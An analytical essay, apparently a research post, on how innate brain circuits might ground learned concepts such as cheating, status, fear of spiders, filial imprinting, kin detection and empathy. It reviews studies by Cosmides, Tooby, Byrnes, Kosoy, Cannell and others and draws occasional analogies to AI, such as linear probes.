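Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient*, tested this prediction with a man called R.M. A bicycle accident at age 25 had damaged the underside of his frontal lobes and the front of his temporal lobes. It had also cut off both amygdalae, structures important for emotion, from their main source of input. The researchers gave him 18 social contract problems and 23 precaution problems, whose difficulty they had checked on 37 people without brain damage. They also tested two patients whose injuries partly overlapped with his.

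| | Precautions correct | Social contracts correct |
|---|---|---|
| People without brain damage (average) | 71.0% | 69.8% |
| R.M. | 70.0% | 38.9% |
| Patient R.B. | 85% | 83% |
| Patient B.G. | 100% | 100% |

R.M.'s gap was 31 percentage points, while the people without brain damage had an average gap of 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 11.5. His errors bore almost no relation to which problems other people found difficult, so he was not simply failing the hardest ones. His family said he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

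This is fairly strong evidence that some part of reasoning about exchange is separate from reasoning about danger, although it comes from one person, and Stone and colleagues acknowledge that a patient with the opposite pattern would strengthen the case. What the separate part does is less clear. R.M. also had trouble recognising which words refer to the mind, agreeing with ordinary judgements 82 percent of the time, compared with 96 and 97 percent for the other two patients. *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, by Ermer, Guerin and colleagues, reports that in brain scans of healthy people, exchange problems engaged areas involved in understanding other minds and precaution problems did not. R.M. may therefore have lost some of his ability to think about intentions, which matter much more when judging whether someone cheated than when judging whether someone took a precaution such as wearing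 a gas mask.

Stone and colleagues point out that damage to either the frontal area or the amygdala alone can impair the ability to understand other minds, but does not seem to impair the ability to detect cheats. Their two comparison patients cannot establish this, because both did well on the tests of understanding minds.

Even a clean separation would not show that the concept of cheating is inborn. Brain damage can destroy the ability to read while sparing speech, although the concept of the alphabet is learned. Stone and colleagues make the same reservation, describing their study as a test of whether the system is independent in adults, whatever its origin.

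### Could children learn it from everyday exchange?

The case for an inborn origin rests mainly on how early and how widely the ability appears. Lawrence Sugiyama, working with Tooby and Cosmides, tested the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar chose the cards that could expose a cheat as often as Harvard students did. They also turned over more of the irrelevant cards than the students did, especially those that might reveal generosity, but they did not choose at random. They were more than twice as likely to choose a card that could expose a cheat as one in the same logical position that could not.

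Paul Harris and María Núñez tested young British children with pictures. A mother tells Carol that she must wear an apron if she rides her bicycle, and the child being tested has to find the picture in which Carol is being naughty. Three-year-olds chose correctly between 72 and 83 percent of the time, but only 40 percent of the time when the rule described behavior rather than requiring it. Four-year-olds also took intention into account, calling a deliberate violation naughty in 81 percent of cases and an accidental one in 10 percent.

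Cosmides and Tooby conclude that general learning cannot explain this. The Shiwiar have far less experience of markets and trade with strangers than Harvard students do, and three-year-olds reason badly about many things they see every day. Cosmides and Tooby add that people encounter descriptive rules and ordinary permission rules much more often than exchanges, yet never become good at finding violations of these rules.

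These arguments are reasonable, but they underestimate how much a learner could get from ordinary life. Cosmides and Tooby themselves say that exchange is part of virtually every human life in every culture. A Shiwiar child therefore has many chances to learn about favours, and a British three-year-old has probably had many arguments over toys and turns. Frequency is also a poor guide to what a learner should acquire. An exception to a rule about wine and red meat does the learner no harm, but a playmate who cheats on purpose is likely to do it again, so a system that learns from reward and looks ahead would have reason to notice deliberate cheats in particular.

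The card experiments also measure which information people look for, rather than what they find rewarding or painful. In a study by Laurence Fiddick, people expected a broken social contract to cause anger and a neglected precaution to cause fear. A theory that the concept of debt is inborn would have to explain that anger, and also the unease of someone who has accepted a favour without returning it. Byrnes, by contrast, tries to derive the sense of debt from feelings about other people's feelings.

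A larger difficulty is explaining how a learned situation gets into the inborn scheme. The cassava problem worked because people learned from a story that cassava root was a prized food and that only those with a facial tattoo could eat it. Some process then had to recognise cassava as a benefit and the tattoo as a requirement. An inborn slot for "benefit" is of little use until a learned concept can fill it, and Turner's address problem applies to the concept of cassava too.

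The slot for benefits to oneself may be the easiest to fill, because the brain can learn to recognise such benefits from inborn signals, as it does with cake. The slot for benefits to other people is harder to fill, since those benefits depend on what someone else wants. The slots for "requirement" and "entitlement" are harder still. Without an account of how these slots get filled, the theory has moved the grounding problem from "I have been cheated" to a few more general concepts.

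### Status and size in infants

Infants seem to understand one form of status before they can speak. Status is another of the concepts that Turner thought no inborn circuit could detect. *Big and Mighty* (Thomsen, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2011) reports five studies with 144 infants. According to Live Science's *Babies Understand Might Makes Right*, the infants watched an animation in which a large block and a small block each crossed the screen, in opposite directions. Then both started across at once and bumped into each other. After a pause, one bowed down and moved aside to let the other pass.

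Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. According to the European Commission, infants watched for an average of 20 seconds when a large block gave way to a small one, and 12 seconds when the small block gave way. Infants aged 10 to 13 months looked longer when the large block gave way, but 8-month-olds did not. The older infants had never seen these two blocks in conflict, so they must have used size to predict the winner.

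Later experiments extended the finding with other cues. Mascaro and Csibra (2012) found in *Representation of stable social dominance relations by human infants* that 15-month-olds, and to a lesser extent 12-month-olds, expect dominance between two characters to be stable. *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access* (2022) used two competitors of the same size, each belonging to a group of three. Infants aged 9 to 12 months expected one to win only if its own group could see the conflict. When one group had three members and the other had two, but a barrier blocked everyone's view, the infants had no expectation about who would win, so they were evidently not just counting allies.

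The difference between 8- and 10-month-olds is compatible with both views. An inborn concept may take ten months to mature, and Tooby and colleagues do not require innate traits to be present at birth. But infants could also learn the pattern in ten months by seeing many large people and objects push smaller ones aside. Looking times show what infants expect, but not whether they care who wins, because a world model can contain expectations about things that bring no reward.

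Physical dominance also covers only a small part of what adults mean by status. LeCun's size does not explain why Marblestone fears his disapproval. In its review of earlier work, *Infants' representation of social hierarchies in absence of physical dominance* reports that children later judge rank from less physical signs: decision power, age and resources by about the age of three, who imitates whom at four or five, and posture and gaze at five or six. This development might start from an inborn link between size and winning, but something would still have to connect that link to the respect of a scientist far away.

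### A coarse inborn world model

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested a more formal version of the inborn view in reply to Turner. In her proposal, the brain starts with a coarse world model that contains just enough concepts, such as "other humans", to define what reward depends on. Learning adds detail to this model but never replaces it. Reward can depend on anything in the coarse model, but not on distinctions that learning adds.

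The coarse model is a kind of partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. It specifies the possible states of the world, how actions change them and what the agent observes in each. Kosoy's variant can leave some of the probabilities open for learning to fill in.

Let s be a state of the coarse model and t a state of the detailed model that a person has learned. Because the detailed model is a refinement of the coarse one, there is a function m that assigns every t to some s. The reward for a detailed state is then

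R(t) = r(m(t)),

where r is an inborn function of the coarse states. If the coarse model includes "a person is hostile to me", then a snub at a conference and a shove in a playground can both map to that state and feel bad for the same reason, even though nobody is born with a concept of a conference.

This would also explain why affection survives a change in a person's picture of the world, one of the puzzles on Turner's list. A medical student who learns that people consist of cells has a new t, but m still assigns certain arrangements of cells to "person", so the reward stays the same. The scheme is limited, however, because two situations that map to the same coarse state must bring the same reward. A sense of debt would therefore require the coarse model to distinguish a gift from a loan, or at least to include some simpler difference that usually separates them.

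Kosoy supports the proposal with mathematical considerations. She thinks there is a simple general theory of agents, that it should explain how an agent can have goals about things other than its own sensations, and that her approach fits this theory better than any alternative she knows. These are reasons to find the design elegant, but they provide little evidence that evolution used it. One critic pointed out that a brain could learn to behave as such a theory prescribes without the genome specifying the theory. Kosoy also leaves open under what conditions such an agent could learn successfully, especially in a world with traps, mistakes it can never undo.

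The main difficulty in applying Kosoy's proposal to the brain is m. In the mathematics, m is guaranteed, because a detailed model without it would not count as a refinement. But a cortex that learns by predicting its sensory input can divide up the world in whatever way predicts best, and nothing guarantees that its patterns will match an inborn list of states. In effect, m does the same job as g, the mapping from learned thoughts to the lines that steering circuits can read. The proposal requires m but does not describe how neurons could build it.

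The inborn model might help to build m if it could recognise some situations without help from the cortex. For example, when a face is in view and a voice is raised, crude circuits might register "hostile person" directly from the senses. The brain could use those clear cases as ground truth for m and then apply m to a letter or a remembered remark. The inborn concept would stay attached to the learned one only while such cases kept occurring or the brain retained what it had learned from them.

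## Simple detectors that train a learned recogniser

An inborn reaction to spiders is easier to explain than one to insults because spiders have a characteristic look. A large spider running across a wall produces much the same moving pattern on anyone's retina, so an innate detector in the midbrain could pick it out without the cortex. The detector need not be accurate. Byrnes expects it to fire at centipedes and harmless spiders, and to miss a venomous spider that sits still, because it responds to blobs and motion.

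The detector alone cannot explain fear of spiders, because it responds only to moving blobs, and people also get nervous when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. Byrnes proposes that the detector trains a second circuit, a learned predictor that receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. When the detector fires, the steering subsystem produces a fright reaction and sends the predictor a ground-truth signal. The predictor then strengthens its connections from whichever cortical neurons are active. After enough encounters, the learned concept of a spider can trigger the reaction by itself, whether a glimpse, a word or a memory brought it to mind.

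This arrangement avoids Turner's address problem. The genome only has to specify the detector, the predictor and their connections to each other and to the steering subsystem, all of which can be in fixed places. The predictor receives a broad sample of cortical signals and learns which ones are useful. It is therefore a candidate for g, the mapping from each person's thoughts to a signal that steering circuits can use.

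In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone explains why evolution trains animals on moving blobs instead of on survival, even though survival is what matters. A signal tied to survival would come too late, because an animal that needed the lesson would already be dead.

### The update rule

A simple version of the learning rule is

Δw = η(y − p)z.

Here z is the activity of a concept, w is the strength of its connection to the predictor, and Δw is the change in that strength. The inborn signal is y, and η sets the learning speed. The prediction p is the sum of w × z over all concepts. A connection therefore changes only if its concept is active and the prediction is wrong. Psychologists have used almost the same formula since the 1970s to describe how animals learn which cues come before food or a shock.

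Suppose that the predictor starts with no connections, that η is 0.5, and that each concept has an activity of 1 when it is in mind and 0 otherwise. Someone then has five experiences:

| Experience | y | p | "Spider" weight afterwards | "Dark corner" weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in a dark corner | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Empty dark corner | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in a white bath | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
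| Empty dark corner | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Spider in a white bath | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

The first encounter makes both concepts equally frightening. Later encounters make spiders more frightening than dark corners, because the inborn signal keeps occurring with spiders but mostly doesn't with dark corners. If a friend now mentions a spider, the predictor outputs 0.875 even though no spider is in view.

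But under this rule, if y is 0 whenever no spider is visible, the friend's remark will cut the "spider" weight from 0.875 to about 0.44, and a few conversations will wipe out the fear. Byrnes avoids this by supposing that the steering subsystem often defers to the predictor, temporarily using the prediction as its own signal, so that y equals p and the weight doesn't change. The steering subsystem ends the fright only after it has gone on for a while and nothing bad has happened. Then y falls to 0 and the weight shrinks, as it does for the empty corners in the table.

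In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses the same arrangement to explain why small children fear strangers. He suggests that an inborn detector for adult humans triggers fear by default, unless learned predictors forecast comfort or affection. If a stranger stays, plays and does no harm, the child has time to calm down, and the predictors learn to associate that adult with feeling relaxed. At the next visit, their forecast of comfort cancels the fear. The child now reacts differently to acquaintances and strangers, although no inborn circuit contains either concept. Byrnes offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits and is not committed to it as an account of real children.

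### How a chick learns its mother

Filial imprinting, in which a young animal learns to recognise and follow its mother, is the best-studied case of a crude detector followed by precise learning. Newly hatched geese usually imprint on their mother, but if she is absent they may follow a person, a boot or a box instead. Byrnes proposes that the gosling has a predictor dedicated to its mother:

1. The genome gives this predictor input mainly from visual areas, and an output line to the steering subsystem.
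2. During a critical period, 13 to 16 hours after hatching, the optic tectum (the bird's version of the superior colliculus) looks for anything roughly like a mother. When it finds a match, it sends a ground-truth signal, and the predictor adjusts until the current sight produces a high output.
3. After the critical period, the steering subsystem sends an error of zero whatever happens, which freezes the predictor.
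4. The steering subsystem uses the predictor's output to reward the gosling for being near its mother, looking at her and planning to reach her.

Byrnes had not read the research on imprinting in depth when he wrote this, but experiments on domestic chicks support several parts of it. Chicks have an inborn preference for hens. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared three breeds and found that, in their first five minutes of seeing anything, chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one. The preference depends on the head and neck, especially the arrangement of eyes and mouth. It is also crude, since chicks will approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator (McCabe 2026, *Filial Imprinting*).

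Chicks quickly learn to prefer an object they have been exposed to. Researchers often train them with a rotating red box or blue cylinder, lit from inside, and then let them choose between the two. The preference score is the percentage of a chick's approach activity directed at the familiar object, so 50 means no preference. McCabe reports that 15 minutes of exposure produces a preference that lasts at least two days. In another experiment, two hours of training with the object chicks had initially liked less raised their average score for it from 39.8 to 73.0.

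The learned recogniser also becomes much more precise than the inborn preference. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks preferred it to another stuffed jungle fowl, even though their inborn preference does not reliably separate a hen from a polecat. Chicks could not do this if a forebrain region called the IMM had been removed before training. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, removing the IMM weakened a preference for a stuffed fowl less than it weakened one for a coloured box. This makes sense if the inborn attraction to fowl lies elsewhere and survives the operation, while the attraction to boxes depends entirely on learning.

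One experiment suggests that chicks attach themselves to patterns of brain activity and not only to sights. Researchers used electrodes to stimulate the IMM with trains of pulses at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, for five hours in total. When the chicks later saw flashing lights, they approached the light that matched the frequency of their stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect.

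None of this establishes Byrnes's proposal that the inborn detector supplies a ground-truth signal. McCabe describes a "two-process" theory in which the inborn preference only draws the chick towards living things, and the chick then learns whatever it spends time near. Chicks imprint on a red box, which has no head or neck, so Byrnes would need a looser detector, perhaps one for conspicuous movement, which also attracts chicks strongly. The two processes also differ chemically, because a nerve poison that impairs imprinting leaves the preference for hens intact.

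The evidence for freezing is also mixed. *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds* calls imprinting irreversible, but in one experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks that saw an unfamiliar object the day after training had a weaker preference for the original. Longer training made the preference more resistant to change. Since chicks remain sensitive for a few days after hatching, these results are compatible with a predictor that freezes later than Byrnes's figure for geese.

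A frozen template also doesn't explain why chicks briefly prefer something slightly different from the familiar object before they settle on the familiar one. McCabe suggests that this preference helps a chick learn its mother's appearance from many angles. If so, the learning involves some inborn preference for novelty as well as a detector and a predictor.

### Faces, hands and gaze

The work on chicks led researchers to look for something similar in human babies. McCabe describes the resulting theory, in which a process called Conspec directs a newborn's attention to faces and a second process, Conlern, learns about the faces it finds. Very young infants look longer at dots arranged like a face than at the same dots upside down. They later prefer real faces to face-like patterns, according to *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*. Critics have questioned the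 methods behind a report that even fetuses respond to face-like patterns. The preference in newborns is better established, but infants could learn part of it in their first hours of seeing people.

Hands are harder to detect than faces because they are small and constantly change shape. Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed in *From Simple Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts* (2012) that a program could learn to find them in ordinary videos without labels. They gave the program a detector for "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image touches a stationary one, which then moves or changes. When people handle objects, the moving patch is usually a hand, so the detector can pick out hands without containing a description of one. The program used the moving patches as training examples and learned to recognise hands, including ones that were not moving anything,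 by their appearance and surroundings.

The program then learned to estimate the direction of a person's gaze from their face, using the position of their hand as ground truth. People tend to look at an object as they take hold of it, so the hand's position at the moment of contact indicates where the person is looking. Mover events trained the program more effectively than the alternative cues the researchers tried.

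This result shows that learned recognisers can form a chain. A detector for one kind of motion trained a recogniser for hands, which provided the training signal for recognising a more abstract property, the direction of someone's attention. A steering circuit might use a similar chain to respond to concepts that no single detector could pick out. However, the program only learned to recognise things and had no reward, and its success doesn't show that babies learn the same way.

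Some evidence suggests that babies learn to follow gaze from simple cues. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* tested a prediction from a robot that had learned to follow gaze. Infants' accuracy differed between horizontal and vertical gaze following, which theories based on an understanding of other people's attention do not predict. The study concludes that a low-level learning process may be enough if the input has the right structure. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen had proposed a more specialised starting point, an inborn detector for the dark pupil against the white of the eye. *Schematic eye-gaze cues influence infants' object encoding dependent on their contrast polarity* notes that humans are sensitive to gaze direction from birth, so learning from hands probably cannot be the whole explanation.

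### How people recognise a sibling

No sense organ detects shared genes, yet people help their siblings more than they help strangers and are usually disgusted by the thought of sex with a sibling. As with insults, a child has no ready-made set of correct answers to check its guesses against. *The Architecture of Human Kin Detection* (Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, 2007) proposes that the mind relies on inborn cues that would have tracked relatedness among our ancestors. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Kin Detection* presents the study as an example of a computational approach to motivation.

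Lieberman and her co-authors asked people about their childhoods and looked for cues that predicted how much they helped a sibling, how much the idea of incest with that sibling disgusted them, and how wrong they thought incest was between other people. Two cues stood out. One is seeing your mother care for the sibling as a newborn, which *Investigating the detection of parent-child relationships in early childhood* describes as the strongest cue in such research. A younger child can't have seen an older sibling as a newborn, so the second cue is the number of years the two lived together while growing up. The researchers suggest that the mind combines these cues into a single estimate of kinship, which then affects both generosity and sexual aversion.

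Inborn cues to kinship should mislead people in predictable ways when family life is unusual. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* found that living together influenced sibling relations more than genetic relatedness did. In Taiwan, some families used to adopt a baby girl as a future bride for their son and raise the two together. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these marriages produced fewer children and ended in divorce more often than marriages in which the bride arrived as an adult. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* cites evidence from Taiwan and the Middle East that people can remain reluctant to marry even where custom favours the match. The Taiwanese couples knew they were not siblings, so their aversion seems to depend on the childhood cue of being raised together rather than on what they believed as adults.

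*Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, however, found that years spent with a sibling of the same sex predicted disgust at incest, while years with a sibling of the other sex did not. One would expect the opposite from a mechanism for avoiding sex with relatives, but the researchers had too little data to explore why.

Some evidence also suggests a sensitive period. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, predicted that closeness in age would matter only for men who had not seen their mother care for their sister as a baby. In that group, men within about three years of their sister's age had a stronger aversion to sibling incest.

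These studies identify the cues but don't show how those cues become linked to the concept of a brother. The first cue requires some way of recognising one's mother, which an earlier process similar to imprinting might provide. Years of living together could then train a predictor on the sight and sound of a particular child, and later just thinking of that child could trigger protectiveness. This is a plausible extension of Byrnes's mechanism, but childhood memories and questionnaires can't distinguish it from the kind of dedicated kinship system Tooby and Cosmides favour.

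### Proxy matching and specification by examples

Jacob Cannell, a researcher who writes about brains and AI, thinks evolution has solved Turner's problem many times by a general method he calls proxy matching. The genome specifies a simple circuit, the proxy, whose activity correlates with that of a circuit the brain will learn. At a critical stage of development, this correlation picks out the learned circuit, which then gradually replaces the proxy. The proxy can be a rough match for the finished concept, as long as it fits that concept better than it fits any alternative available at the time.

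Cannell uses as evidence the characteristic errors he expects when childhood is abnormal. For example, a chick may follow a human, and relatives raised apart may feel attracted to each other. Pictures can also cause sexual arousal. People get angry at inanimate objects, which suggests that a crude cue underlies anger. He proposes two stages for jealousy. Inborn cues first attach attraction to a particular person. Signs of interest such as smiles, laughter and touch then help to identify the thought that this person is attracted to somebody else.

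Byrnes's learned predictor is one way to build proxy matching: the proxy is y, and the update rule finds the correlation. Cannell accepted that this would work in a straightforward way but doubted it was complete. He thought the brain would also need strong built-in expectations to pick out the right concept. The mother predictor's bias towards visual input is a small example of one.

The critic who suggested that a genome could find the concept of a tree from a few crude images offers a different generalisation, in which stored examples or constraints pick out a concept and only need to be roughly right. For example, a concept of death is good enough for survival if it captures the fact that a dead lion can't attack you, which people in every culture accept even though they disagree about ghosts. The critic doubts that the method would keep working for a very capable AI with unfamiliar concepts.

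Another participant in the discussion replied that children often have to be told that death is bad and not just a long sleep. If the genome made the concept of death frightening, children should dread death as soon as they understand it. People could also come to fear death without any inborn link, because death prevents them from getting other things they want. The critic conceded that the fear might derive from other fears, but thought some of those would still be abstract.

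Proxy matching resembles specification by examples, because each time an innate detector fires, it labels the current thought as an example. Over a lifetime, this produces the kind of list that specification by examples requires. But with proxy matching, the genome does not have to store the examples, because they come from experience. This makes proxy matching the more plausible of the two for spiders and mothers. Specification by examples could in principle reach concepts without a sensory signature, but nobody in the discussion described a circuit that could carry out the search.

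Both proposals also face the problem that a limited set of examples fits many concepts. If a child sees spiders only in the cellar, those examples don't determine whether the predictor learns to respond to spiders or to cellars.

### Why the rest of the room stays harmless

Byrnes has discussed at length an objection based on the cellar problem. When a spider appears, the person's cortex may also represent the corner, the fabric of their shirt and the friend standing next to them. The update rule strengthens the connection from every active concept, so the person should come to fear all of these too.

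Byrnes answers that fewer concepts are active than the objection assumes. The spider detector also triggers an orienting reflex, which turns the eyes and head towards the spider and draws attention to it. Attention can shift about ten times a second, so by the time the predictor updates, the person is mostly thinking about the spider. In the numerical example, if attention reduced the activity of "dark corner" from 1 to 0.2 during the first encounter, its weight would rise by 0.1 instead of 0.5, while the weight for "spider" would still rise by 0.5.

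His critic then imagined someone seeing a spider land on an old exercise bike in a basement. The person would probably be looking straight at the bike, yet few people would come to fear exercise bikes. Byrnes largely accepted that the bike would become evidence of danger, as would the basement and the lighting, but each would be weak evidence, perhaps too weak to notice when the person meets it alone. The effect would be stronger if the person met the same bike in the same basement under the same light. If spiders jumped out of five bikes in five different places over a few months, the person would clearly fear bikes, and many uneventful encounters with bikes would erase that fear.

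This defence is reasonable and testable. If it is right, people who have had one fright should show a small bodily reaction to the objects they were looking at, and the reaction should grow when several of those objects appear together. Byrnes says the account matches his own experience, but introspection is weak evidence for reactions that may be too small to notice.

Attention might also matter more than Byrnes assumes. Another commenter on Turner's essay said that research on snakes and spiders has shifted from the idea of an inborn fear towards that of an inborn tendency to notice their shapes. In the update rule, the detector would then increase z rather than supply y. Some other event, such as a bite or a parent's scream, would have to provide the fright, and the learner would associate it mostly with the snake because the snake had most of the learner's attention.

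### What happens when concepts drift

A predictor detects a concept through its connections to particular neurons, but the neurons that represent the concept may change. Suppose four neurons represent a gosling's mother, each with a weight of 0.25, so that the predictor's output is 1 when all four are active. If two new neurons with zero weight later replace two of these, the output falls to 0.5, although the gosling still recognises her.

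This does little harm in the case of spiders, because the detector keeps firing at real spiders and the update rule gives weight to the new neurons. A frozen predictor doesn't get this correction, so Byrnes's account of imprinting requires either that the predictor's input neurons stay fairly stable or that enough of them keep their roles.

McCabe reports that the number of IMM neurons responding to the training object in chicks was unstable during the first day. It rose after training, fell, and then rose again to about three times its original level roughly 24 hours after training began. Chicks that could rest in the dark from 5 to 11 hours after the start of training reached an average preference score of 84.8. Those whose rest was disturbed during those hours and who slept later averaged 56.2, and their neurons' response to the object fell back to about its level at the first test.

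The memory also spreads to another region, which researchers have not identified. If the right side of the IMM is intact after training, then within about a day a chick can recognise the object without the IMM. A predictor that had frozen its connections to the IMM a few hours after training would then work poorly. But all these changes happen in the first days of life, when the steering subsystem could still be correcting the predictor. They are good reason to expect the predictor to freeze late, but they don't show whether a frozen predictor would fail over the following weeks.

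A reader asked Byrnes whether months without seeing a human face might let the concepts behind a person's social feelings drift away from their predictors. Byrnes replied that drift might be much slower. Adults can recall and understand memories from decades earlier, which he takes as a sign that the brain's links to its concepts stay basically stable after early childhood. This is suggestive, but memories could also last because parts of the cortex adjust to one another as they change, and a frozen predictor could not adjust with them.

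### Does the mechanism ever leave the senses?

Turner accepts inborn circuits for sensory input and does not dispute that imprinting happens, but objects that it was never a case of information inaccessibility, because the mother is visible. By contrast, Turner had tried to think of a proxy for "someone is cheating me" that would explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats, and found every candidate implausible.

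Turner gave a similar reply to a commenter who wondered how the genome could identify a person's family. The commenter suggested an inborn circuit that stores the face a baby sees most often, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. The first version would also identify adoptive parents as family, as happens in real life. Turner agreed that the genome could build such circuits but thought they would probably not locate the concept of family in the person's world model.

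The objection is right that an innate detector needs a sensory pattern, but the predictor that the detector trains can receive signals from anywhere in the cortex, including areas that respond to language and memory. This is how a spoken warning can cause fear of an unseen spider. Imprinting is weak evidence that a predictor can respond to an absent object, because researchers usually test it with the object in view.

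McCabe describes a study in which ducklings imprinted on a pair of objects with either the same shape or different shapes. When they later chose between two pairs of new objects, they preferred the pair with the familiar relation. A version with colours gave a similar result. The ducklings had learned something about sameness or difference that went beyond the particular objects they had seen. However, the relation was still visible, and they needed examples of it.

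The mechanism can therefore work for an abstract concept if a simple signal accompanies it often enough during learning. Spiders, mothers and childhood companions all meet this condition. An angry face or a raised voice might serve as that signal for some insults, but not for polite ones. Cannell groups anger, vengeance and justice together as forms of punishment, and infers that a proxy exists from the fact that people get angry at objects. But he doesn't identify the proxy that would mark an act as unfair, and someone being cheated may see only a friendly smile.

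## Bodily feelings as the connection to other people's minds

A polite insult may not trigger any inborn detector for sights or sounds, but steering circuits also monitor the body. They register pain, temperature, goosebumps and a racing heart, none of which has to be learned. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the genome connects to learned concepts through these bodily signals.

In reply to Turner, Kulveit pointed out that evolution had given organisms goals long before the cortex existed. Organisms without a nervous system find food, avoid danger and reproduce, and a single cell reliably grows into an elephant. Circuits for regulating the body therefore already existed when the cortex evolved. The genome could connect the cortex to those circuits through interoception, the sensing of one's own bodily state, without having to locate the right concepts in the cortex.

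In Kulveit's account, the cortex predicts its inputs, including those from the body, and the animal acts to make some of these predictions come true. The genome can fix a prediction in advance, such as "I am not hungry". Hunger makes this prediction false until the animal eats, so learning about food helps the cortex keep it true. Concepts that help to predict bodily states are tied to the old circuits from the start, so few connections need to be made later. Kulveit suggests checking this by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, since the thought alone sets off bodily fear.

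Neuroscience supports parts of this picture. Barrett and Simmons (2015) treat the inside of the body as part of the world that the brain has to predict, along with sights and sounds. Researchers at Mass General Brigham used a powerful MRI scanner to look for connections already known from other mammals. They found two-way links between areas that help manage the body's needs, such as the anterior cingulate cortex, and areas that sense its condition, such as the posterior insula. But Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist write in *The neurobiology of interoception and affect* that cognitive science still lacks a clear mechanistic model of how signals from the internal organs become feelings.

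Turner agreed that the original essay should have discussed the older circuits, but asked what evidence shows they give the genome access to abstract concepts. Turner also could not see how bodily signals would make love for one's family easier to specify. The wiring studies do not establish access to abstract concepts, because the insula and the cingulate could be connected even if the connection carried no information about status or fraud. The example of the armed stranger is also weak evidence, since a learned predictor trained on pain and loud noises would produce the same fear.

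Kulveit's argument also doesn't explain why insults make the heart race in the first place. A cortex that predicts bodily states will link insults to a racing heart only if they already have that effect. But Kulveit does identify a small set of signals that both subsystems can use, and Byrnes proposes that the brain uses the same signals to register what other people feel.

### Finding the concept of a feeling

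In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes illustrates his version of the idea with a punch in the stomach. A predictor has learned that the thought "my stomach is getting punched" comes before a cringe. The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates a different but overlapping set of neurons, so the predictor produces a weaker version of the same output. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, in which the thought of another person's feeling involuntarily activates one's own feeling-concepts for a fraction of a second.

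That version left two problems. The steering subsystem has to tell this signal apart from other passing feelings, such as those from imagining the results of one's own plans. The response also has to survive correction, because the predictor keeps forecasting a cringe when nobody has hit you. *Spatial attention as a "tell" for empathetic simulation?* (2024) was Byrnes's first attempt at a marker for the signal, based on where a person's attention is directed in space. He now calls that post wrong, and his current answer is in the May 2026 revision of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*.

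Byrnes begins with a predictor that learns only while you attend to your own body, and explains the role of attention by comparing it with vision. If you imagine a singer's new dress while looking at a swamp, activity in your higher visual areas temporarily doesn't have to match the input from your eyes. When you pay attention to the swamp, it does. Similarly, an itchy insect bite draws your attention to your body, and the feeling-concepts active at that moment have to fit the actual sensation.

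The predictor receives these feeling-concepts as input. Its ground-truth signal is a state of the steering subsystem, such as arousal, the bodily and mental activation that marks a situation as important. Whenever you attend to your body while aroused, the predictor strengthens its connections from the active feeling-concepts. Eventually it responds to the idea of arousal, wherever your cortex stores it. Other predictors could learn to respond to the ideas of distress, anger or pleasure in the same way.

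Learning has to stop at other times because the concept a person is thinking about no longer matches what their body feels. Someone absorbed in a novel may be thinking about a character's intense rage while feeling little or no anger. If the predictor learned from such moments, it would start to associate the concept of rage with a calm body.

Byrnes compares this arrangement to a linear probe, a simple classifier that AI researchers train to detect one concept in a network's internal activity. For example, to test whether a language model represents that a text is in French, a researcher records the model's activity on many texts, labels each text as French or not, and looks for a weighted sum of the activity that matches the labels. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand which parts of the network matter. In the brain, the steering subsystem's own state supplies the labels. The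 genome doesn't have to specify where the concept will form, as with the spider predictor.

A probe detects whatever correlates with its labels, which may not be exactly the intended concept. Byrnes accepts this and expects the arousal predictor to respond to many concepts of feelings, each in proportion to how much arousal it involves. He thinks some cultures probably have no concept of arousal itself.

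The brain may also have several predictors for one signal. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor uses sights and sounds, and learns to predict that you will be stressed when Zoe approaches. Another uses only feeling-concepts, so it doesn't respond to Zoe being stressful company, but it does respond if Zoe herself seems stressed.

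### From your own distress to Zoe's

Noticing a person triggers what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex. Inborn detectors for faces, voices, touch or smell can set it off. He is confident that such detectors exist, because nearly all animals behave differently towards members of their own species. The detectors also train a predictor, which can then trigger the reflex when you merely think of someone. Marblestone's embarrassment about LeCun depends on this predictor, because LeCun is absent.

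The reflex directs attention to the other person and briefly away from your own body. Your feeling-concepts no longer have to fit your own heartbeat, so they settle into whatever pattern best fits the rest of your thought, which is about Zoe. If she has just sighed and put her head in her hands, the concept of distress is likely to become active. You could have learned this association by noticing what you do when you are distressed.

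A gate then passes the predictor's output to the steering subsystem only while the reflex is active. The output that gets through therefore carries information about someone else's feelings, and inborn circuits can respond to it with reward, aversion or another reaction.

That reaction may be unkind. People may enjoy learning that a rival is suffering, and an angry person may get angrier when they notice that the other person is calm. Byrnes distinguishes this brief signal from ordinary empathy, which lasts longer and often takes effort. He suggests that ordinary empathy occurs when the prediction is strong and lasting enough for the steering subsystem to defer to it, so that your feelings come to match the other person's.

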